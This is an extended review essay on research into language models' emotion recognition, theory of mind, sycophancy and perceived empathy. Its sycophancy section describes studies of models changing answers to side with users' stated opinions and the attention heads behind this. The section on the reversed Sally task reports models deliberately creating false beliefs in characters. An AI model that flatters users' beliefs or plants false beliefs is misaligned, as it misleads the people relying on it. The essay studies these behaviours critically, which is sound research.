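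Valence predictions were much better when speakers talked about something that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues rated the samples for personal significance on a scale from 1 to 5, using criteria such as whether an event was real or hypothetical. The language model gpt-oss-20B reached a CCC of 0.8 on the most significant MuSE monologues and 0.7 on the equivalent IEMOCAP segments. For samples rated 1 or 2, CCC was nearly zero in MuSE and about 0.25 in IEMOCAP.

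If the significance scores are reliable, this would be encouraging for chatbots, since people who confide in them are usually talking about something important. However, gpt-oss-20B also assigned those scores, and nobody asked the speakers what mattered to them. The researchers checked a random tenth of the scores for obvious errors. The model may have given high scores to the passages in which feelings were easiest to read, in which case the result would partly reflect how clearly the passages expressed those feelings.

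The researchers defend their result by noting that significance scores had almost no correlation with valence. But there could still be a simpler explanation. If the model gave high scores to both very happy and very unhappy monologues, the two would cancel out and the correlation would still be close to zero. A group with moods at both extremes is also easier to score well on, because telling the very happy monologues from the very unhappy ones is enough to get a high CCC.

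### Where models did better

Empathic accuracy is how closely an observer's estimate of someone's feelings matches that person's own report. *Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) compared the empathic accuracy of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini with that of 127 students, using emotional stories people had told about their own lives. Some students watched videos of the storytellers, and others read transcripts. The models received only the transcripts, but they were at least as accurate as the students for both positive and negative emotions.

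The students who could see faces and hear voices had no advantage over models that could do neither. Oded and colleagues conclude that words alone can support accurate judgements, and that people may not make full use of them. The abstract of their preprint, also called *Reading Between the Lines*, attributes "empathic accuracy" to the models. The journal abstract uses "emotional-appraisal" for the models and keeps "empathic accuracy" for the students, although the journal version's title still applies "empathic accuracy" to both.

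If people aren't very accurate at judging what a writer feels, a model that matches them won't be either. In *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples’ smartphone communication*, Steinebach, Stein and Schnell (2025) had 51 German-speaking couples text each other through a special app. During a chat, both partners rated their own mood and guessed the other's. Across 960 exchanges, the correlation between the guesses and the partner's own ratings was 0.37 for valence and 0.07 for arousal.

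Most of these couples had been together for years. Their guesses also depended more on their own mood than on their partner's. In a statistical model that included both, the guess rose by 0.26 points for each one-point rise in the partner's valence and by 0.42 for each one-point rise in the guesser's own. Psychologists call this assumed similarity. It isn't always a mistake, since partners' moods tend to move together, but someone who has had a good day can easily miss that their partner hasn't.

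That makes the findings on transcripts and social media posts easier to reconcile. Models did at least as well as strangers in both studies, but in the study of posts, a model beat strangers and still disagreed with the writer much of the time.

#### Diaries

For *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) asked 108 adults to record a one-minute video every day for two or three weeks about the day's most significant event. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the transcripts for five kinds of psychological difficulty, and the researchers averaged the models' scores. The participants also completed an 81-item questionnaire about the same difficulties at the end of each day.

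The models' scores correlated with the participants' own at an average of 0.42 when the researchers compared people's overall levels, but 0.28 when they compared daily changes in the same person. The first figure reflects how well the models detected that Ana is generally more troubled than Ben, and the second how well they detected that Ana is having a worse day than usual. The second is more relevant to a chatbot replying to her. Correlations were highest for negative affectivity, a tendency towards distress such as worry, at 0.61 between people and 0.43 for daily changes.

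Ringwald and colleagues point out that 0.42 is nearly identical to the agreement earlier studies found between people's views of their own difficulties and the views of those who know them (0.43 to 0.45). That is impressive for a model working from a few minutes of speech, but the instructions made the task easier by telling participants to say how they felt during the event. The questionnaire covered problems such as aggression and impulsiveness as well as distress, so this isn't a direct test of recognising emotions.

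#### Answers to "How are you feeling?"

SemEval is an annual competition in which research teams build systems for the same language tasks. Task 2 in 2026 used texts by US service-industry workers, who answered "How are you feeling?" with a short essay or a list of feeling words. The workers also rated their own valence and arousal. The training data contained 2,764 entries from 137 people.

*UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that ranked first of 25 in assessing these texts. The system used GPT-5 and reached correlations of 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal, compared with 0.56 and 0.30 for the organisers' baseline, a simple regression on top of an older language model.

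Hryhoryeva and colleagues attribute the arousal result, an apparent exception to the failures with monologues and couples, largely to writers whose earlier entries and ratings were available to GPT-5. A similar GPT-5 setup scored only 0.36 for arousal on the development data. Perhaps each person uses the arousal scale fairly consistently but in their own way, so a model needs examples of how that person has used it.

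Much of the remaining signal seems to come from emotion words. Tee (2026), in *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, combined RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, with a dictionary of words rated for valence and arousal. The system averaged 0.55, compared with about 0.61 for the winner. This is unsurprising given that nearly half of the training entries were lists of feeling words. However, the winning system did equally well on valence on the essays alone. Those essays still answered a direct question about feelings, which someone complaining to a chatbot about work may never do.

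Another part of the competition asked teams to predict how a writer's mood would change by the next entry. The best systems that Hryhoryeva and colleagues built for this used only the writer's identity and recent ratings, not the text. Recent ratings help partly because someone who has just given the highest possible rating can only stay there or go down. Still, the language models the researchers tried didn't beat a baseline that used only the previous rating.

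### Agreement among observers

Studies report much higher agreement when they compare a model's ratings with those of outside observers instead of the person who had the feelings. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) had six trained students rate nine emotions in 450 things that clients said in therapy. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for ratings on a scale, averaged 0.74 between Gemini 3.5 Flash and the students, and 0.73 among the students themselves.

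By this standard, the model was as good as another student. But the clients never said what they had felt, so the students and the model could have made the same mistake. This type of intraclass correlation measures the reliability of an average over several raters, which is higher than that of one rater. The ordinary correlation between model and human ratings averaged 0.64. The researchers chose Gemini because it did best among six models on the same sample, which probably inflates its results slightly.

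Chen and colleagues measured rapport between therapist and client from an observer's point of view and found, to their surprise, that it didn't predict how much clients disclosed in the next session. One explanation they offer is that clients' and observers' views of the relationship are not strongly related. The same could be true of some of the emotions. The model and the students agreed least on fear, surprise and depression, and a client can be depressed without sounding depressed.

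Observer ratings are reasonable for judging how something comes across, but they aren't enough to determine what someone felt. They may suit the question of whether a reply seems empathetic, which Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues studied by comparing models with experts and crowd workers.

### Why the results differ

The table shows how much the comparisons with people's own reports vary in design.

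| Study | Material | When people rated themselves | Models | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Social media posts, most with images | Between a day and a year later | F1 0.40 | F1 0.28 to 0.32 |
| El-Tawil and colleagues, MuSE | Two-minute monologues | Straight afterwards | CCC about 0.3 for valence, 0 for arousal | CCC 0.35 for valence, −0.18 for arousal |
| El-Tawil and colleagues, IEMOCAP | Acted segments averaging 11 words | After watching the recording | CCC 0.36 to 0.42 for valence, 0.17 to 0.53 for arousal | CCC 0.78 for valence, 0.56 for arousal |
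| Ringwald and colleagues | One-minute diary entries | End of the day | r 0.42 between people, 0.28 from day to day | r 0.43 to 0.45, from earlier studies |
| Hryhoryeva and colleagues | Essays and feeling words | With each entry | r 0.67 for valence, 0.55 for arousal | Not tested |
| Steinebach and colleagues | Couples' text messages | During the chat | Not tested | r 0.37 for valence, 0.07 for arousal |

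Models and human observers both did worse on the MuSE monologues than on the IEMOCAP segments, even though the monologues are about 25 times as long. Longer texts contain more clues, which may help, but length can't be the main explanation for better results.

The timing of the self-report probably matters more. El-Tawil and colleagues suggest that observers agreed more with IEMOCAP speakers' self-ratings because those speakers rated themselves afterwards. Someone who watches a recording of themselves sees the same face and hears the same voice as an observer, so their rating may partly reflect how they came across rather than what they felt. If so, the scores are better partly because the self-ratings measure felt emotion less accurately. We can't be sure, because IEMOCAP speakers were also acting, and actors try to make emotions visible.

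What people were asked to write about also matters. The SemEval writers and the diarists were told to describe their feelings, while people posting on social media were addressing friends or strangers and had no reason to make their emotions clear to a researcher. Conversations with chatbots probably include both kinds of writing, so we shouldn't apply either set of results to all of them.

The measures also aren't interchangeable. An F1 of 0.40 on 28 categories isn't necessarily worse than a correlation of 0.42, because F1 measures whether the model picked the same labels as the author, while correlation measures whether its ratings rise and fall with the author's. A model that labels a text "excitement" when the author chose "joy" gets no credit under F1, but would be almost exactly right on a valence scale. Correlation also doesn't penalise a model that consistently exaggerates. Hryhoryeva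 and colleagues noticed that their models tended towards stronger ratings, so they told the models to choose the weakest rating that the text supported.

### Is the writer's own report good enough?

All of these studies treat the person's own report as the right answer. Steinebach and colleagues call the difficulty with this the criterion problem: people may not have perfect access to their own feelings, and their reports can be biased. So when a model and a writer disagree, the model isn't necessarily wrong.

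Some of the self-reports in these studies look careless. Hryhoryeva and colleagues mention SemEval writers whose ratings never changed from one entry to the next. Li and colleagues flagged 9.2% of their writers' labels as impossible to justify from the post. They sensibly kept those labels, because a label that looks wrong to a reader may still be what the writer meant. Removing every surprising label would leave only those that matched readers' own judgments.

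Clinical psychology trainees had interviewed the diary study's participants beforehand, so the self-reports could be compared with the interviewers' ratings. For two of the five difficulties, antagonism and anankastia (excessive self-control and rigidity), the participants' daily reports and the models' scores both had almost no correlation with those ratings. The models' scores for negative affectivity correlated at 0.54 with the interviewers' ratings, which is some evidence that the models pick up real distress and not just a style of answering questionnaires.

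Unreliable measures also limit how high a correlation can go. In classical test theory, the highest expected correlation between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Ringwald and colleagues report a reliability of 0.70 for the models' scores. If the participants' own ratings were equally reliable, even a model that tracked exactly the right thing would reach only about 0.70, and a correlation of 0.42 would look much better than it does against a maximum of 1.

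A low score could mean that the model misread the text, that the text didn't contain the answer, or that the writer gave a poor report, and the score alone can't separate these causes. Comparing models with human readers on the same texts helps somewhat. If neither can match the writer's report, as with arousal in MuSE, it is less likely that the model misread the text. If people clearly beat the models, as with valence in IEMOCAP, they must have had clues to the emotion, although the IEMOCAP observers may have found them in a voice or a face.

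A better study would ask people, immediately after writing, what they felt and, separately, what they meant to convey. They would answer in their own words as well as on scales, and say how much the subject mattered to them so that no model had to guess this. Asking some of them again a few days later would show how stable their answers are, and therefore how high a model could reasonably be expected to score.

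The texts should be real messages that people send to chatbots, including the earlier parts of the conversation and excluding images. Strangers and close friends should read the same messages as the models, because a model that beats a hurried crowd worker may still understand the writer less well than someone close to them. Researchers should also report how well models track changes in each person's feelings, since a model can get a respectable correlation just by learning who is usually unhappy.

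The scoring should also allow for texts that contain too little information. Li and colleagues let annotators and models mark a post as "unrecognizable", but their main results don't show whether the models used that option when they should have. For "I'm fine, just tired of everything", the reply "I can't tell. What do you mean by 'everything'?" should score higher than a confident "sadness", even if sadness turns out to be right.

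## Tests of perspective-taking

A chatbot can identify a writer's feeling and still misjudge what the writer knows, wants or believes. Perspective-taking tests check for that mistake, but *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) cites a finding that 75.5% of theory-of-mind measures cover only beliefs, not emotions, desires or intentions.

### A false-belief story

The best-known test of belief is a story about two girls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look first when she comes back for her marble.

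Sally will look in the basket, because she doesn't know that Anne moved the marble to the box. A test-taker who considered only where the marble is would say the box, so the right answer is supposed to show that they can keep Sally's belief separate from the facts. Children usually begin to do this at about age four. A second-order version asks, for example, where Anne thinks Sally will look.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, give two conditions for a valid test of this kind. The other person's mental state must differ from the test-taker's own, and no easier process should be able to produce the right answer. The Sally story meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet with language models, because their training text almost certainly includes the story and many variants of it. A model could get the right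 answer by learning that the character who left the room always looks in the original place, without using any information about what Sally saw.

### The early dispute

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models without anyone training them for it. His evidence came from forty new false-belief tasks, written by hand so that the models could not have memorised them. The research assistant who wrote them didn't know the hypothesis.

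*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 got 93% right on perspective-taking tests, about the level of a nine-year-old. Under stricter controls, GPT-4, a newer and better model, performed like a child of six or seven, which illustrates how much these comparisons depend on the scoring.

Tomer Ullman replied by making small changes to the stories. In one standard task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character can see the popcorn and has no false belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes many examples in which GPT-3.5 passed the original task but failed the altered one.

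The same work defends the models on the grounds that they learn only from language and have never seen a transparent bag. This defence is weak, because text alone is enough to learn that people can see through transparent things. A stronger defence is that the model may have overlooked a single word, as a hurried human reader might. But if missing one word led the model to give the standard answer, it was probably relying on the standard story.

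Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested this suspicion more widely in a paper named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him. They too found that changing the context could make a model fail, which suggested that the models relied on shallow patterns.

James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared language models with people on five kinds of test. GPT-4 did about as well as adults on the Strange Stories, which test understanding of things such as sarcasm and white lies. That result is harder to explain with a rule about characters who leave rooms, but the test still uses only questions about short written stories.

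FANToM, a 2023 benchmark by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, asked several types of question about conversations, all depending on the same reasoning. Someone who realises that a character missed part of a conversation should get all of them right. The models did poorly when they had to do this, so a correct answer to one question was not good evidence that the model had worked out who knew what.

### What newer models do on story tests

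Ullman's altered stories are public, so later models may have trained on them. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote a new task for each of his principles and gave these tasks to recent models, along with the Sally-Anne and Strange Stories tests. They focused on reasoning models, such as GPT-5, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. They also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off, which shows more directly what the extra steps contribute.

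The reasoning models handled altered stories and reworded instructions better. De Haan and colleagues argue that these models have become more reliable at finding the right solution but have probably not acquired a new form of theory of mind. They base this partly on research suggesting that reasoning training makes models more likely to reach solutions they could already find.

That explanation is plausible, but the scores can't rule out the alternative. Someone confiding in a chatbot benefits from the reliability either way. The scoring also has a more practical problem. De Haan and colleagues gave credit for both the answer and the reasons behind it, and they treated the models' visible reasoning as those reasons. They acknowledge that models don't always write out the reasoning that led to their answer.

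The largest of the recent story tests is *CogToM* (2026), by Tong, Yue and colleagues. It has 8,513 four-option items in Chinese and English, based on 46 types of task, most of them from psychology. The researchers gave the items to 22 models, five times each with the options in different orders, and told the models to reply with just a letter.

Models from 2023, such as Llama 2, got 45 to 55% right. The best models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, got more than 80%. On the types of task used in earlier benchmarks, most items had an average score of 90 to 100%, even with the older models included, so these tasks are no longer useful for comparing strong models.

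Scores were also high on items about emotions and desires, mostly between 80 and 95%. However, the characters are invented and the answer key comes from annotators, so these items have the same limitation as the emotional intelligence tests. Models averaged about 95% on a task about people having several desires, but only about 60% on another desire task, the "yummy-yucky" task, which psychologists devised to test whether toddlers realise that another person may like a food they themselves dislike.

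Models did worst on perception, where they had to work out what another person could see or otherwise sense. The median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Tong and colleagues conclude that models struggle to separate their own perspective from someone else's. A score below chance does suggest that something consistently draws models to a wrong answer. They may be answering from the view of the scene they were given, or the questions may be faulty. The instruction to reply with a single letter would lower scores further, since spatial problems are hard to solve without intermediate steps.

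GPT-5.1's score is slightly suspect because the researchers used GPT-5.1 to write most of the items. When its answer differed from the human annotators' answers, a researcher revised or discarded the item. This probably removed some bad items, but it also removed some of GPT-5.1's mistakes. Qwen3-235B did about as well without writing any of the test, so the general improvement since 2023 doesn't depend on GPT-5.1's score.

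### Predicting someone and responding to them

In all of these tests, the model answers questions about a character, but a chatbot has to decide what to say to someone. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, argue that a model's good answers about other agents are weak evidence of how it will treat them.

They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. For an interaction of T rounds, they measure literal theory of mind by its errors:

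L = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

The a terms are the other agent's actual actions, and the â terms are the model's predictions. φ determines how the actions are described, for example as individual moves or as signs of an intention, and D measures how far apart the two descriptions are. In these experiments, D is the percentage of moves the model predicted wrongly.

They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is the reward a model misses by not responding in the best way:

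Δ = (r₁* − r₁) + (r₂* − r₂) + … + (r_T* − r_T)

Here r is the reward the model received in each round, and r* is the reward it would have received from the best possible response to that partner.

Suppose a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always plays rock. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. After a few rounds, the model should predict rock every time and therefore play paper. A model that picked its moves at random would average 0 points a round instead of the 1 it could have had, so its regret would be 1 point per round.

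Riemer and colleagues ran this experiment with partners who always made the same move. They prompted each model separately for its predictions of the partner's moves and for its own moves. Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of the partner's moves correctly. If it had played the best response to each prediction, its regret would have been 0.048 per round, but its actual regret was 0.971, almost as bad as random play. The best language model in this first experiment, Mixtral, had a regret of 0.542. A simple program that learned from experience which moves worked best had a regret of 0.083.

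The gap also appeared in a cooperative game and in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Putting the model's prediction into the prompt before it chose a move didn't close the gap either. Mixtral's regret at rock, paper, scissors was still 0.643 with its own predictions in the prompt.

#### How far does the argument go?

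A model that keeps choosing at random against a partner who has played rock fifty times in a row has failed to use what it predicted. Playing each move equally often can be defended as a sound strategy because no opponent can exploit it, and Riemer and colleagues accept that this can make sense when every player is an AI system trying to win. The defence doesn't apply here because the partner isn't trying to exploit the model.

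The best reply comes from another of their experiments, in which they told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to play, so it had nothing to infer about the partner. Its regret was still 0.238, or 0.153 when the instructions put more emphasis on maximising its reward. Those losses must come from difficulty in choosing a move, perhaps because the prompt was long, and not from a failure to understand another agent. The simple program did better than any of these models, though it has nothing we would normally call a theory of mind.

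Riemer and colleagues would not object to the program's success, because they define the ability by what an agent does, not how it does it. But a high regret score then has at least two possible causes. The model may have misunderstood its partner, or it may have understood and chosen badly. Developers would need to fix these problems in different ways, so both the functional test and the literal one are necessary.

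Results from a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also support this conclusion, but with the opposite pattern. Its regret was just 0.074 against partners who always made the same move, slightly better than the simple program's, but it predicted only 63.7% of their moves. Its regret rose to 0.906 against a partner whose moves depended on the model's own.

Something similar may happen in emotional conversations. In tests by Lv and colleagues, GPT-5 often recognised an emotion but answered with a list of solutions, so recognising the emotion correctly did little to help anyone who wanted comfort.

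#### Tests that require action

Most of the models tested in the matrix games are now old, and newer experiments suggest that the gap has narrowed for some models. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally story. They asked the model to make a character believe something, rather than to say what the character believes, and let it move people and objects between rooms. For example, to give someone a false belief about where an object is, the model could let them see it in one room, send them out and then move it.

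The researchers wrote 120 goals and set each in five places, such as a hotel and a military base, to make 600 tasks. Some goals were second-order, such as making one person believe that another person believes something. Each task also had a question-and-answer version, in which the model read a story that achieved the goal and had to answer every question about it correctly. The table gives the success rates, calculated from the researchers' counts, for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

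| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | Under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the questions but succeeded in only a third of the tasks when it had to act. A ranking based on questions alone would have put it ahead of GPT-5, which succeeded at acting more than twice as often. This result strongly supports Riemer and colleagues' main point, in a more natural setting than rock, paper, scissors.

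GPT-5 had no such gap overall, but its answers poorly predicted its actions on any given task. When acting, it failed 20% of all tasks and 27% of the tasks whose questions it had failed. Slater and colleagues can't explain this, though they suggest that models trained as agents may handle tasks better when acting.

Forty people also did 15 tasks each. They scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and their results varied less across settings than GPT-5's did. The comparison is imperfect because people used a drag-and-drop screen and had to pass two easy tasks to take part. The characters in the tasks also went wherever they were sent and had no wishes of their own, which makes them much easier to deal with than real people.

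All the models, like the people, were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for safety, but the gap may just reflect the extra work of hiding something, and it was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model. The study also doesn't show when a model would choose to mislead someone, since the researchers set all the goals.

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) found a similar difference between generations using another behavioural test. Models released before mid-2025 failed all of its tasks, while newer ones matched people at modelling what others know. Even the best models failed to model their own knowledge unless they could write out their reasoning first.

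#### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a game that depends on tracking who knows what. The game, called the Epistemic (A)symmetry Schelling Task, is named after Schelling points, choices that people converge on without communicating because they stand out. Two copies of the same model each receive a profession and a list of four words, and they win if they choose the same word.

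In one game the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". If both know the other's profession, the natural choice is "stitches", which suits both. If the tailor knows the surgeon's profession but the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's, both should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring and the tailor should realise that. If neither knows the other's profession, the researchers expect both to choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either job.

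The study tested 14 models on ten pairs of professions, under all three conditions and with three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,260 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. When only one player knew the other's profession, most of the other models reached the expected word in 20 to 30% of games, compared with about 6% for random choices. The usual mistake was that the better-informed player didn't allow for the other's ignorance.

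When neither player knew the other's profession, nearly all models failed unless instructed to think about what the other player knew. Even then, most succeeded only 10 to 30% of the time. They tended to choose the word for their own profession, as if the other player had the same associations.

This last condition may be unfair. A surgeon with no information about the other player can see that "scalpel" is a risky choice, but has little reason to prefer "bicycle" to "fabric". People might fail this condition too, but Rocca and colleagues haven't yet tested them. The condition with one informed player is more convincing because the expected answer follows from what each player knows.

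The researchers conclude that only frontier models, the most capable ones, can handle the game. That conclusion rests on a single model, because they tested no large model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so the word lists may suit its own associations, and it judged the reasoning of all the models. The researchers did find many games in which models correctly tracked what both players knew but still chose the wrong word. Some models had made a similar mistake in rock, paper, scissors.

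### Understanding users without taking their side

Suppose Sam writes to a chatbot, "My sister cancelled dinner again. She obviously doesn't care about me." Sam knows that she cancelled but may not know why. He probably feels hurt. Tonight he might want to send her an angry message, but after a day's thought he might prefer to ask whether something is wrong. Sam's point of view includes what he knows, what he feels, what he wants now, and what he would endorse on reflection.

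It would be much simpler for the chatbot to agree with Sam that his sister doesn't care and tell him that he deserves better. That would treat his belief as a fact, much like assuring Sally that her marble is in the basket. A reply such as "That sounds painful, especially if it keeps happening. Did she say why?" acknowledges his feelings without assuming that he is right about his sister.

The Sally story has a reliable narrator, who tells us where the marble really is. Sam is both the narrator and the person whose beliefs are in question. His sister might say that she was working a night shift, or that Sam had cancelled the last three times. The model has heard only Sam's account, so it could understand perfectly how things look to him and still not know whether he is right about her.

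Assuming that Sam is wrong would be no better, because the model has no evidence for that either. The model can ask what happened, or explain how its advice depends on facts it doesn't have. False-belief tests rarely reward either response, since the story includes everything needed to answer the question.

#### How to measure siding

*THESIS-MoE* (2026) counts an answer as sycophantic only if the model changed it because the user stated a belief. This definition is more useful than treating all agreement as sycophancy, because the user may be right. The paper compares the model's answers to each question with and without the user's opinion.

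A model can reasonably change its answer after learning what someone believes, because a person's belief is sometimes evidence. *BASIL* (2025) tries to separate reasonable changes from unreasonable ones by comparing three versions of a question, in which the belief is stated by nobody, by a third party, or by the user. It measures each change in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the claim.

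Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 50% at first, 60% when a stranger believes it, and 80% when the user does. The log odds rise by 0.41 for the stranger and by another 0.98 for the user. If the user has no better information than the stranger, the second increase suggests the model is siding with the user.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tested models from seven families on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. A statement such as "I believe the right answer is…" swayed models from all seven families. Claims about the user's expertise made no significant difference. This is hard to explain if the models were treating the opinion as evidence, since an expert's opinion should count for more.

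However, the quality of a source does have some effect on models' answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when a user's belief conflicted with a claim from an apparently reliable source in the same prompt, models more often agreed with the source. Sam's conversation has no such source unless he supplies one.

These methods work well for exam questions but need adjusting for personal conflicts. Sam knows more than a stranger about whether his sister cancelled, and far more about how he feels, so a model should give his word more weight on both. His claim that she doesn't care is different because it concerns her mind.

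Researchers could give a model two accounts of the same events, one from Sam's perspective and one from his sister's. The model should recognise that each of them is hurt, since both can be. But if it tells Sam that his sister is entirely to blame and tells her that Sam is, it has taken the narrator's side both times.

#### Tests with real users

Evidence from real users is scarce. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing it. The researchers wanted to know whether improving a model's scores on existing theory-of-mind tests would also help in conversations. They adapted four methods for conversation, two that change the model's instructions and two that train it further. They applied these to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, except for one training method that GPT-4o didn't support. The methods had already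 improved both models' scores on existing tests.

Methods for improving theory of mind did not reliably help with practical tasks. Across simulated conversations about mathematics, physics and moral questions, GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 83.2% to 83.4% at best, and none of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement. In counselling conversations, GPT-4o's ratings showed a small but statistically significant improvement. Extra training significantly lowered the ratings of Llama's replies for safety and ethics, so better theory-of-mind scores can come with less suitable support.

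Gong and colleagues also recruited 100 people online. Each chose a situation that meant something to them, such as a job crisis or academic pressure, and talked about it for three rounds. In each round, they ranked replies from different versions of the same model without knowing which version wrote each reply. The researchers conclude that the improvements were often too subtle for people to notice.

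People may well prefer the reply that takes their side, so a preference ranking doesn't show whether the model had worked out what they knew, felt or wanted. The comparisons with writers' own reports do check this for feelings, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent check for users' beliefs or for what they would endorse on reflection.

Such a check would be simple. Before the conversation, participants could write down what they know about the situation, what they are only assuming, and what they hope to do. The model would then infer the same things from the conversation, and participants would score its answers. Asking them a week later what they wish they had done would give a rough measure of what they endorse on reflection, though by then they would know how things turned out.

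### What happens inside the model

We can also look for representations of a person's beliefs in a model's internal activity. If a model can keep those beliefs separate from the facts, it should process "Sally thinks it's in the basket" differently from "it's in the basket".

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, looked for this difference in models that process video as well as text. They built 1,296 short scenes in a simple grid with three rooms and two characters. A character who closes a door can no longer see what happens on the other side and may end up with a false belief.

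The researchers examined the models' attention heads, which are components that move information between different parts of the input. For each head they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the head's activity x and estimates the probability that a statement is correct:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(xθ + b))

The weights θ and the constant b are learned from examples. If a probe does well on new scenes, the head's activity contains information that separates correct statements from incorrect ones. Many heads in the middle and later layers distinguished what was true for a character from what was true in the scene.

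A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses this information to answer questions. So the researchers also shifted the activity of the most informative heads in the direction the probe had found, and the model's scores on the belief questions improved, which is better evidence that the information affects its answers. Still, beliefs in this grid follow directly from who was behind which door, so they are far simpler to work out than what Sam believes about his sister.

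The most relevant studies for chatbots are those on users' stated opinions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies attention heads that respond to a user's stated opinion. Disabling these heads made the models much less sycophantic while leaving their factual accuracy largely intact. So models represent a user's stated opinion internally and use it at least partly to agree with the user.

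This is weaker than it may sound, because the user had stated the opinion outright. Detecting "I think the answer is B" requires no inference about unstated beliefs. The heads also don't account for every kind of sycophancy, because pushback with no content, such as simply telling the model it is wrong, involved a different mechanism.

It is also unclear whether developers could stop models from siding with users without changing anything else. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy made models much less sycophantic. The models kept most of their other abilities but became less responsive to new information in the conversation, including corrections from reliable sources.

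The two results are compatible, because a model can become worse at taking in new information and still answer factual questions well. For Sam, the ability to take in new information may matter more. If he writes back, "I was wrong, she was in hospital", a model that has learned to discount what users say might keep advising him as if his sister didn't care.

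## Ratings of empathetic replies

Most claims that chatbots are more empathetic than people come from one kind of experiment. Researchers take a description of someone's problem, often a forum post, and get one reply from a person and another from a model. Raters who don't know who or what wrote each reply then score both for empathy, usually from 1 to 5. The scores measure perceived empathy, and nobody in the experiment has to know how the person with the problem felt.

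### Two early experiments

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 195 medical questions that physicians had already answered on a Reddit forum. Licensed clinicians gave 45.1% of the chatbot's replies an empathy score of 4 or 5, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' replies. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of their evaluations. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reports the empathy gap as an odds ratio of about 9.8, but that is the ratio of the two percentages, and the odds ratio is about 17.

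The physicians had little reason to write warmly or at length. Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* that they were volunteers answering in their own time. Their replies averaged 52 words, while ChatGPT's averaged 211. These brief answers to strangers don't show how the same doctors would talk to frightened patients.

Lee and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They chose 15 Reddit posts about parenting, relationships and work, and asked a research assistant trained in psychology to write the reply that would best help each person feel better. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral answered the same posts, and all replies had to be 100 to 150 words long. Each rater saw all the replies to a post in random order. The raters consistently found the models' replies more empathetic, so length and haste can't fully explain the models'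 higher ratings. However, one person wrote all the human replies, and another writer might have done better.

### The medical evidence

Richter and colleagues reviewed research on how language models affect communication between physicians and patients, and found ten suitable studies from 2023 to early 2025. Eight measured empathy, and four of those reported it in a form the reviewers could combine. The combined difference was 1.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 1.60.

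The individual results vary too much for that average to be a good guide. In a German study, 64 patients gave ChatGPT-4's answers an average of 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and physicians' answers 2.70. In a study of 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis, ChatGPT scored only 1.38 points higher than neurologists on a scale from 10 to 50. On questions about inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT scored 3.98 out of 5 and the specialists 3.95.

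The bowel disease study also included excerpts from consultations with several turns, in which the raters found ChatGPT less empathetic than the doctors. This is only a small part of one study, but it matters because people confide in chatbots through conversations, and almost all of the review's evidence comes from single replies.

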